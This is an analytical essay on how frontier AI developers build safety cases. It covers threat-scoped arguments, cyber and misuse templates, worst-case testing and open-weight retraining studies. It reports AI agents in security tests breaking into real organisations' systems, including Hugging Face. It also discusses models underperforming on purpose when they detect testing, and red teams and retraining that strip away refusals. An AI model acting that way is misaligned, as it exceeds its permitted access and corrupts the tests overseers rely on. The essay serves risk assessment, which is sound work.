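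Almost none of this depends on the customer's line of work. If the hospital and an advertising agency used the same interface and had similar records, they would get much the same safeguards, even though the hospital's mistakes could kill someone. The main exceptions are the trusted access programmes, for customers who want more help with something on the list of threats. OpenAI reviews an organisation's intended use before it relaxes the safeguards for sensitive biological work.

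The card includes tests on self-harm, safety for teenagers and other everyday harms. OpenAI built many of these tests from difficult cases and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. A hospital therefore couldn't use these scores to work out how often its own tool would fail.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, changes the context more than any access tier. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it, and retrain it to stop refusing. Under the OpenAI framework, testers should therefore retrain a model themselves if the company plans to release its weights. Releasing the weights also counts as a change in deployment conditions, like adding a significant new feature, and may mean the existing reports no longer apply.

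When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' similar models already pose. If a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. So a model that fails OpenAI's test could pass it later with the same safeguards.

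A model can also be dangerous before customers have access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this, which implies that they weren't fully in place during the test. Even a sound safety argument about the public service would not have covered the test, where the harm began.

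OpenAI has since put more weight on where a model is in its development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it committed to stronger safeguards at every stage of training. Its September text on safety cases for training scoped the argument to an activity, the training run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for what it can access. For example, it now believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access.

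These stages are closer to operating contexts in the older sense. A training run uses known computers, known staff and a network that engineers can cut off, so a reviewer can check whether the actual conditions match the documented ones. External deployment is much harder to describe because it includes use by hospitals, insurers and everyone with a free account.

### Why do developers scope by threat?

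The developers' most common reason is that the most severe risks should take priority. OpenAI believes that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new dangers on this scale, and it set a high bar so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". DeepMind makes the same point with its phrase about proportion to severity.

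This is a good reason to spend more effort on the risk of biological weapons than on discharge letters, but it isn't evidence that the letters are safe, and OpenAI doesn't claim it is. A reader could still finish a long system card thinking the company has made a complete argument for the model's safety, when the formal finding of sufficiency covers only the tracked risks.

A better argument for the threat-scoped approach is that some attacks span several contexts. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful. Suppose someone studies a program's weak points in the public chat service, tests one of them in a coding product and finishes the exploit in another firm's app. Three assessors who each examined one product might all find nothing wrong. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk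 across the whole operation or campaign, which an assessor confined to the hospital's tool couldn't do.

Open-ended use is also a reason to test the model at full strength, because a developer that can't predict the uses can still try to find out what the most capable attacker could do. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may eventually get from the model.

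A threat-scoped case still needs someone to anticipate how the model could be misused. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for doing this remain immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. It also notes that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its context, including its prompts, connected tools and downstream systems. A developer that leaves operating conditions undefined because the uses are open-ended still has to make assumptions about tools and settings when it designs its tests.

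The other main reason is that a company can write a threshold before the model exists, whereas the hospital can't assess its tool until it has a model to build with. Safeguards take time to prepare, and OpenAI says it will start work on them when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. DeepMind applies some mitigations before a model reaches the relevant level. Setting a threshold early also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results and with a launch date approaching, that the danger starts just above the level its model has reached.

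OpenAI fixed only part of this in advance. In April 2025 it published the wording of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it had not specified which safeguards would be enough for a model that crossed it. It had to work much of that out in the summer of 2026, when the model was already in development. In biology, it introduced three of its four tests for the Critical threshold in the Astra card and described their warning levels as preliminary. Outside readers therefore learned those levels on the same day as Astra's scores.

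## How is an argument about one threat built?

A system card contains test scores and a release decision, but readers often have to infer the reasoning that connects them. Since 2024, researchers have written out that reasoning for hypothetical models. They start with a claim about one threat and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. They also have to make many assumptions about the world outside the model, such as who the attackers are and how quickly anyone would notice an attack.

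### Where the method comes from

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, supplied much of the vocabulary. They define a safety case as a rationale that an AI "macrosystem", if "deployed to a specific setting", is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The definition depends on four terms:

- The macrosystem is the AI models together with the ordinary software and the people around them. One example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, plus the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the scope of deployment.
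- The deployment setting is whatever the macrosystem interacts with, such as users, online services and physical infrastructure. A footnote says that other industries often call this the operating environment.
- The deployment window is the period during which the macrosystem operates in that setting. To extend it, regulators would have to reassess the case.
- A catastrophe is large-scale devastation of a stated severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

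The probability of a catastrophe during the window must be below an acceptable threshold (their example is 0.1%). If the window is a year, that is 10,000 times the limit of one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Both numbers are only illustrations, but a model could easily meet the looser limit and still far exceed the stricter one.

This definition is closer to the safety engineers' version than later practice might suggest, because it names a specific setting. The procedure that goes with it is also closer to theirs. Developers first describe how they have configured the macrosystem and where it will operate. They then replace "won't cause a catastrophe" with more concrete outcomes to rule out, for example that the model develops weapons of mass destruction. This step divides the case by threat. Next they justify their claims about the setting, for example that companies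 with permission to retrain the model will follow the terms of service. Finally, they split the macrosystem into smaller parts and assess the risk from each part alone and from the parts interacting.

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types:

- Inability: the AI can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the AI can't cause one while certain protective measures are in place.
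- Trustworthiness: the AI could cause one, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge that the AI is safe.

They expect developers to rely on these roughly in that order as models become more capable. A control argument fails without its controls, and a trustworthiness argument can fail if the deployment environment differs from the test environment. An inability argument, however, should hold even if someone runs the model on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

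Buhl and colleagues use an inability argument in their sketch, but they still require the developer to state a scope, including assumptions about how people will use the system and how well its safeguards work. If the case relies on the thresholds in a company's framework, the developer also has to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

### The cyber inability template

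In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an inability argument about cyberattacks down to individual test results. They chose cyberattacks because researchers understand the routes to harm fairly well, and inability because it is the simplest kind of argument. The template contains no real model or scores. The table below shows its main steps, with the assumptions behind each one about the world outside the model in the right-hand column.

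| Step | What the developer claims | What has to be true outside the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top claim | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The developer releases it in the stated way |
| Kinds of attack | The system gives no uplift in known kinds of attack and poses no risk of new kinds | Someone would spot a new kind of attack in time, and the developer could and would withdraw the system |
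| Risk model | The system can't raise a technical non-expert to the next skill level for attacks on critical infrastructure | The attackers, their budgets and their targets are as described |
| Proxy tasks | The system falls short on exercises that stand in for real attacks | Real targets resemble the exercises, and real attackers perform like the people who set the baseline |
| Test result | The system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice | Attackers can't get more out of the system than the testers did |

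The top claim is one branch of a larger case that Goemans and colleagues leave for others to write. That case would divide the system's total risk into domains such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Its writer would have to show that the list includes every major domain, and that risks that are acceptable separately don't add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues state the risk limit in words because they don't think anyone can yet reliably check a numerical limit.

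They also say that a real case should specify the deployment context in more detail, such as whether customers reach the model through the developer's servers or can download it. So the developer has to describe the release even though the central claim is about what a model can't do. This description is much less detailed than the hospital's, because it leaves out how anyone uses the model.

The next step separates conventional attacks, which use known techniques, from novel ones. For conventional attacks, the claim is that the system would not help attackers "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards". The template defines a realistic setting by the prompts, "practical and typical" enhancements and resources that people may use with the system. An enhancement could be further training or supporting software, and a resource could be internet access. The claim covers only these settings,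 and what is typical can change with other people's tools and habits even if the model stays the same.

Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. Unlike an inability argument, this depends on the developer keeping control of the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded copies. Goemans and colleagues add that the plan could fail because the harm might come faster than the response, or because a company has strong commercial reasons not to switch off its product.

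For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. Attackers fall into seven tiers, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced nation state. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" tries to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as an energy or water supply. The attacker might be a data analyst with some technical skill, up to $1,000 and several weeks available. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

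In the template, uplift means raising an attacker to a higher tier. A model that let an apprentice carry out ten times as many attacks at the same level would therefore provide no uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a better framework would include the number of attacks. They also leave out AI systems that act on their own, which they still considered speculative in 2024. The template's attackers are all human, so none would fit the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

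A developer can't ask testers to attack a real power station, so it gives the model proxy tasks. In the template these are capture-the-flag exercises, where the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. To interpret a score, the developer needs to know how well people in each tier do unaided, ideally from an experiment. But volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals, and a company that wants to launch its model has a reason to choose exercises the model does badly on.

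Finally, the developer runs the tests and reports that the system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out. How hard the testers have to try depends on the attacker in the risk model. Ordinary prompting might be enough to represent the data analyst. A nation state is harder to represent because it may spend between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation and may have private data on software flaws, which it could use to train the model further. Goemans and colleagues also mention that a model could deliberately do badly, though they thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

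A reviewer reaches the conclusion by working back up through the steps. If the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could, the low score shows that the model is bad at the exercises. If the exercises also resemble real attacks, the model can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level. If that is the easiest route to serious harm, a premise that itself needs a good deal of testing, the harder routes are probably closed too. If the monitoring also works, the developer will catch new kinds of attack before they do unacceptable damage. If any one of these premises fails, the top claim loses its support.

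### What happened when others filled in the details

The template's claims are either true or false, with no indication of how confident anyone should be in them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to address this by expanding the branch on novel attacks with hypothetical details. In their example, monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the developer takes the system offline within one more, for a total of seven days. They then claimed that a novel attack would cause no more than $1 billion of harm in seven days, citing as evidence that no earlier novel attack had exceeded that amount in the same time.

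They acknowledge that this version covers only monetary harm. Their expansion introduced that restriction, since Goemans and colleagues define cyber risk to include injury, environmental damage and interference with people's rights. The mistake is easy to make because a measurable claim needs a unit, and money is the obvious one. But an attack that shut down a hospital's records and delayed its operations could kill patients while costing far less than $1 billion, and it would be acceptable under the expanded claim.

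Another weakness of the evidence from past attacks is that it shows how much damage people did without the AI system in question, while the branch is meant to deal with attacks unlike earlier ones.

Barrett and colleagues also found reasons to doubt the seven-day figure. Attackers try to avoid detection, and some have exploited software flaws for long periods before anyone noticed. A drill might show that staff can take the system offline in a day, but executives might not follow the plan when a real shutdown would cost a lot of money.

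Small doubts about the parts of an argument can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. The timing claim depends on three claims with evidence and four assumptions that connect those claims to each other or to the evidence. If these seven components are independent and each is true with probability *p*, all seven are true with probability *p*⁷. For 95% confidence overall, *p* has to be about 99.3%. With lower example probabilities, including 60% for detection within a day, Barrett and colleagues calculated an overall confidence of about 20%, while a more cautious method gave zero.

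Those results don't show that a model is dangerous. Splitting one vague claim into four precise ones lowers the calculated figure, so more thorough writers get lower results. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the method, advise against relying on the absolute values. Still, seven components are a small part of a full case, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of the ones that predict what attackers and executives will do.

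Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely each of the template's eight objections was to hold up. They used 50 instances of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, and told each to answer as a particular kind of expert. Seven objections got estimates between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that the model schemes to hide its abilities, got 19%. When they repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates varied by only a few percentage points. This consistency is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the instances are copies of one model and share its blind spots.

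A more useful suggestion is their new category, "contextual doubt", which covers doubts about outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer can't control. They relate it to the operational design domain. A case for the hospital's tool would list most of these conditions in its description of the setting, where a reviewer could check them. The template has no such description, so the conditions appear later as reasons to doubt the conclusion.

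Researchers have also started to estimate some of these outside conditions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025) describes nine risk models that break cyberattacks into steps and uses them to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. These estimates include the extra attacks that the skill tiers miss. A claim about an AI model's risk then also depends on estimates of how many people want to attack something.

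### What changes when the model is capable

A developer can't use an inability argument if its model has the dangerous ability. OpenAI is in that position with Astra in both biology and cybersecurity, although it treats the biology rating as a precaution. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a case for this situation, again for a hypothetical developer. In that example, tests have already shown that the unprotected model could help someone cause large-scale harm, so the developer has to show that safeguards keep the risk low.

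The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't increase expected harm by more than a threshold, *T*. The harm might be measured in deaths per year or financial damage. Clymer and colleagues leave each developer to set *T* by turning the risk levels in its own framework into a number. The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, checks users' identities, and runs separate programs that block harmful questions and answers. It bans persistent offenders and reports the worst to the authorities. It also pays people who report weaknesses, and it updates the safeguards every 24 hours.

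The developer then hires a red team, a group of people who try to get past these safeguards, and measures how long the safeguards delay them. Time matters because the case is about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it, and many people give up. If someone is willing to spend three months and the safeguards use up two of them, that person gets no further than they would in one month with an unprotected assistant.

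The risk calculation combines the number of attempts, the harm from a success and the chance of success:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The chance that someone succeeds after spending time *t* is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of time people are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below *T*.

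Clymer and colleagues don't work through a risk figure in the text, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose ten people a year make an attempt, and a success would kill 1,000 people. Their average chance of success is 1 in 10,000 without the assistant and 2 in 10,000 with it. Expected deaths are one a year without the assistant and two with it, so the uplift is one death a year. If *T* is two deaths a year, the developer can release the assistant. But if 100 people a year make an attempt, the uplift is ten deaths a year and the release is unacceptable, even though the model and its safeguards are the same.

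So the claim depends on how many people attempt the harm, which the developer can't control and can only estimate. The formula also assumes the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, so it underestimates uplift if a helpful assistant encourages more people to try. Changes outside the model can also affect the result. For example, if power grid operators fix more of their software flaws, attacks succeed less often and the estimated risk falls.

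The developer's response time also matters. Safeguards that worked in testing may fail later, when far more people are looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, and the developer recalculates the risk as results come in. The UK government's AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on the case, describes the result in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as "a continuous signal of risk during deployment". If the risk is forecast to exceed *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

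To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach *T*, because people who had just gained full access still needed time to make progress. They describe the one-month period as arbitrary. They also assume that news of the failure wouldn't attract more attempts, which seems optimistic.

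Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work for threats that develop quickly. In OpenAI's test, Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. A browser attack is far from a catastrophe, but a developer with a model like that couldn't count on having a month to respond.

Many of the claims in this case rest on "expert assessment", including the claim that the model's numbers are conservative. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its main advantage is that a reviewer who expects 100 attempts a year rather than ten can change that number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

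### Where each argument stops holding

If an inability argument is sound, the developer doesn't need to know who the customers are or keep any safeguards running, because the model would not pose the threat in question wherever it ran and whoever used it, even if it were stolen. The claim can still become false if someone builds better supporting software or finds a better way to retrain the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then withdraw the model or add safeguards. If it has published the weights, it can do neither, so Goemans and colleagues want a more future-proof argument for such a release.

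A safeguard argument covers only versions of the service that have the safeguards, so it doesn't cover stolen weights or an internal test with the protections turned down. Clymer and colleagues include a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place. Their evidence is the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. A reviewer should ask for more evidence if a foreign government might want to steal the model.

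Real cases are likely to mix the two. The inability template relies on an off switch for novel attacks, and the safeguard case contains an inability claim. Before calculating anything, the developer has to argue that the assistant can add significantly to the risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. A developer could not make this argument about Astra and cyberattacks, because OpenAI's Critical rating means the model may be able to carry out serious attacks without human help.

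The difference would matter if the hospital ran the model on its own machines to keep patient records off outside servers. A sound inability argument about biological weapons would still apply there, but a safeguard argument would apply only if the hospital also ran the blocking programs, kept them up to date and noticed attempts to get round them.

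## What does reasoning from the worst-case context presume?

A developer that can't test every use of a model can look for the use in which a given harm is most likely, and test that. If the risk is low enough there, it should be low enough everywhere else. Inability arguments depend on this reasoning. The testers switch off the safeguards, supply good tools and assume a user who wants to do harm. The developer then treats every real setting as milder than the test.

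As before, *r*(*h*, *c*) is the yearly probability of harm *h* in context *c*. Let *C* be the set of all contexts, *c*\* the worst of them for that harm, and *L* the acceptable limit. The argument is:

1. *r*(*h*, *c*\*) < *L*.
2. For every *c* in *C*, *r*(*h*, *c*) ≤ *r*(*h*, *c*\*).
3. Therefore, for every *c* in *C*, *r*(*h*, *c*) < *L*.

The logic is valid, since nothing can exceed the limit if the highest value is below it. But nobody can observe either of the first two lines directly, and a developer who wants to use the result has to rely on five premises:

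- The set *C* includes every context the model will meet.
- Someone can tell which context is worst without measuring the risk in all of them.
- The test is at least as severe as that worst context.
- A low risk per use keeps the total risk low, however many uses there are.
- The worst context stays the worst when people add new tools, spend more computing power on each answer, or fine-tune the model (train it further after release).

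The argument also supports conclusions about milder settings only if the model passes. A pass clears the model for all of them, but a model that fails with all its safeguards off might still be safe enough in the hospital's tool for discharge letters.

### Does the set include every context?

Developers describe contexts by their limits, for example as any setting in which an attacker has up to $1,000, several weeks and the tools now on the market. This works much like an operational design domain. Its advantage over a list of uses is that it also covers products nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay within the limits.

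Someone still has to get the limits right. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so they ask only that the developer show its red team is about as good as the likely attackers at finding ways to do harm. To do that, the developer must judge who those attackers are, what resources they have and how badly they want to succeed, and it can't learn any of this from testing the model.

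Goemans and colleagues call the uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases". In cybersecurity, this uncertainty arises partly because governments keep some attack methods secret. A developer could ask a national cybersecurity authority for help, but an outside reviewer would then have to trust a list of methods that the reviewer, and perhaps the developer, had not seen in full.

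For everyday uses, companies tend to concede that general tests aren't enough. NVIDIA, which offers Meta's open-weight model Muse Glimmer on its site, recommends that customers run tests for their own application because "testing cannot cover all deployment scenarios". This is good advice for a hospital, and it means that even a very good general test result can't replace the hospital's own tests.

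Developers also have to count their own laboratories as contexts. In several incidents in 2026, models taking security tests reached the systems of real organisations. The safety of those tests depended on the false assumption that the test environment was closed off.

### Can anyone tell which context is worst?

Because *r*(*h*, *c*) is a number, the contexts can be ranked for a given harm, and a finite list must have at least one worst context. An open-ended list may have none, because someone could always build a slightly more dangerous setting. Even when a worst context exists, it is hard to identify in advance.

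For deliberate misuse, there is a good argument that testers can identify the worst-case context. An attacker with more tools, more time and no safeguards to get past can do everything a more restricted attacker can, and can ignore anything extra that doesn't help. Removing restrictions therefore never reduces the most an attacker can achieve. This argument needs no data, and it explains why developers test models that almost never refuse.

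Reasoning from the worst-case context presumes that someone is looking for the most harmful option, which a patient reading a discharge letter isn't doing. When harm is accidental, an extra tool can raise or lower the risk. A drug database might catch a wrong dose, or an out-of-date entry in it might supply one, so a tester can't find the worst context just by adding tools.

The worst context also changes with the harm. A model that refuses to discuss overdoses may protect a suicidal teenager from encouragement to self-harm, but the same refusal could fatally delay a nurse's treatment of a poisoned child. A developer would need a separate worst case, and probably a separate test, for each harm it wanted to rule out.

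Even for attackers, the setting where they can do the most with a model may not be the one with the most uplift, since uplift is the difference the model makes. An expert can get the most out of a model but may need it least, while a novice needs the most help but often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The model could make the largest difference for someone in between, such as a student with a year of laboratory work, and a developer that tested only novices and experts would miss it.

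The cyber inability template relies on another ranking, of attack routes by difficulty, when it asks developers to test at least the easiest ones. That is reasonable if the tasks that people find easy are also easy for a model, and if experts know which tasks those are. Models often do well at tasks that people find hard, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that both conditions hold.

### Is the test severe enough?

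The worst-case argument requires an upper bound on what a model can do. When testers get a model to do something dangerous, they learn only that it can do at least that much. A failed attempt establishes an upper bound only if nobody else could have done better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that standard tests of a model's inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on the worst case. The framework covers models whose weights anyone can download, and it treats testing after hostile retraining as a necessary step before their release.

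OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether hostile users could retrain the model to reach a High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

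*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff played the attacker and retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in each field. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't have built such a model from scratch. The staff also had OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers would have.

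They found that an attacker could remove nearly all the model's refusals without making it less capable. Retraining raised its biology scores substantially. Even so, the retrained model beat o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and by a single point. OpenAI's tests also showed that it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored about the same as o3 on outside tests by SecureBio.

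Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the tasks, and it mostly failed because of general problems such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field.

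Wallace and colleagues say that the simulated networks were less complex than real company systems. This simplicity strengthens an inability argument, because a model that can't break into a simple network probably can't break into a complicated one. It would be a serious weakness if the model had succeeded, because success on a simple network wouldn't show that real ones were in danger. A score of zero also doesn't show how far the model is from its first success, though the hints help a little with that.

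The study is among the best public examples of a worst-case test, but it has two limits as a ceiling. The conclusion leans on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, so an error in that judgement would carry over. Wallace and colleagues also give several reasons why a determined attacker might do better than they did:

- Their training sets were fairly small, and the cybersecurity set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.
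- They used simple supporting software and did not combine the model with others.
- They did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which seemed remote to Goemans and colleagues in 2024. By July 2026, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, called abilities and behaviours that undermine human control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". One of their examples is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. If the model then holds back, the test is milder than the worst case, even though the testers did nothing wrong.

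Retraining is the main check on this, because it rewards the model for doing its best. Clymer and colleagues rate it highly as evidence but say researchers don't yet understand well when it works. For example, the model might be able to do a task by a method that the training examples don't show, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

### What happens in a real laboratory?

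Most evidence about biological uplift comes from written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead reports an experiment in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

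The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with AI models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the data fit a modest benefit best, but they are also compatible with no benefit or a doubling.

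So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to settle whether the models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

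Written tests may overstate what a novice can do with a model, which favors the worst-case argument. The 2025 models did very well on biology questions, yet the participants struggled to get accurate, specific help from them, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. If that pattern holds, a developer that relies on written tests errs on the side of caution, at least about novices.

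But the trial was not a worst case, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as one. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. An attacker might practise for months and use newer models or software built to guide someone through laboratory work. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because it provided an equipped laboratory and the materials and simplified some of the work. A tester therefore can't rank the trial as more or less severe overall than a real attack.

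The results also count against the idea that experts can rank tasks by difficulty. Growing cells in culture was expected to be hard for novices because it relies on skills usually learned from a teacher, but 55.3% of the internet-only group managed it. Other tasks were harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of people without the models and 27% of people with them would complete the core tasks. These predictions were about two times the actual rate for the first group and five times for the second. A developer that asked such experts for the easiest route to a weapon could have received a confident but wrong answer.

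### Does a low risk per use keep the total low?

The conclusion of the formal argument is that the risk is below the limit in each context. But Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million a year applies to all contexts combined, so how much people use the model also matters.

**Illustration, with invented figures.** A specialist tool gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and people use it 10 times a year. The expected number of harmful answers is

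0.001 × 10 = 0.01.

A public chat service gives a harmful answer 0.001% of the time, and people use it a billion times a year. The expected number is

0.00001 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000.

The chat service's failure rate is a hundredth of the specialist tool's, but it gives a million times as many harmful answers. Someone who chose the worst context by failure rate would test the specialist tool and miss nearly all the harm.

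A developer could try to fix this by setting a very strict limit on each use. If *p*\* is the highest chance of causing the harm in any one use and there are *N* uses, the total chance is at most *N* × *p*\*. To keep the total below one in ten million over a billion uses, *p*\* has to be below one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). No test can measure a rate that low, because *n* independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so the developer would need about 30 quadrillion trials without a failure.

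Most uses are not attempts at mass murder. If only 100 of the billion are, each can be allowed a chance of success of up to one in a billion. Showing that the chance is that low would still take about three billion clean trials, and the developer would have to know that there were only 100 attempts.

Counting failures can't establish a claim of this kind. The developer needs a reason why the attempt would fail, such as an essential step that neither the model nor the attacker can do. If the model adds nothing to the chance of success, it makes no difference whether 100 people try or a million. But a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts lets more through as attempts increase. This difference is the main reason worst-case reasoning suits inability arguments better than safeguard arguments.

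Rare inputs cause the same problem. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs that make a model misbehave catastrophically and are rare enough for testers to miss but common enough to turn up in use. If one input in a million has this effect, 10,000 test inputs have about a 1% chance of including one, but a billion real inputs would include about 1,000.

In cybersecurity, scale is a large part of the danger. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm there to come from skilled attackers who use AI to run more operations than they could otherwise staff. The skill tiers in the cyber inability template don't measure that increase in scale.

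Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this objection in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk calculation, but that developers often treat it as the result. The score leaves out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm would unfold. Touzet and colleagues also complain that published estimates tend to ignore how one event affects the chance of another. This omission matters for a model that many companies use, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. If the model has learned a wrong dose for one drug, the errors will all fall on patients who take that drug.

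### Does the worst context stay the worst?

A test result describes the model and the tools available at the time. The argument depends on that result holding for as long as people use the model, or at least until the developer tests again.

Wallace and colleagues tried to improve gpt-oss's performance by giving it more computing power at run time. In biology, taking the most common answer from several copies of the model brought no improvement. In cybersecurity, none of the extra methods they tried added more than four percentage points or would have brought the model up to o3's level. This is some evidence that their results were fairly stable against the methods OpenAI's staff knew about in 2025.

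Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve three-quarters of the professional-level hacking challenges if it could try each one 367 times. Someone searching published code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would probably give themselves away long before the last one. More computing power therefore makes the code search much more dangerous and the network attack only slightly more so, which means that which of the two is more dangerous could change even if the model stays the same.

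New supporting software can also make an old test result out of date. Clymer and colleagues point to the discovery that models do much better when they reason step by step, and they expect more advances like it. Some developers now retest a model when they expand what it can do or use. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, for example, assesses the new version in relation to such "increased affordances". Meta can plan for its own changes but has much less warning of what customers or attackers will build.

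The premise is weakest for open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* asks developers to consider a range of possible descendants of the model, because other people can retrain it, merge it with another model or otherwise alter it, and current safeguards typically fail against these changes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research in which even well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. A hospital that fine-tuned an open model on its old discharge letters could do the same without noticing.

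Reassurance from comparisons with other models can weaken as more models are released. OpenAI was partly reassured about gpt-oss because other open models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues recognize the danger that a series of releases, each a small step, could together bring open models up to High or Critical. For example, if each new model scores three points above the best existing one, ten releases add 30 points, even though each of the ten developers can truthfully say that its release made little difference.

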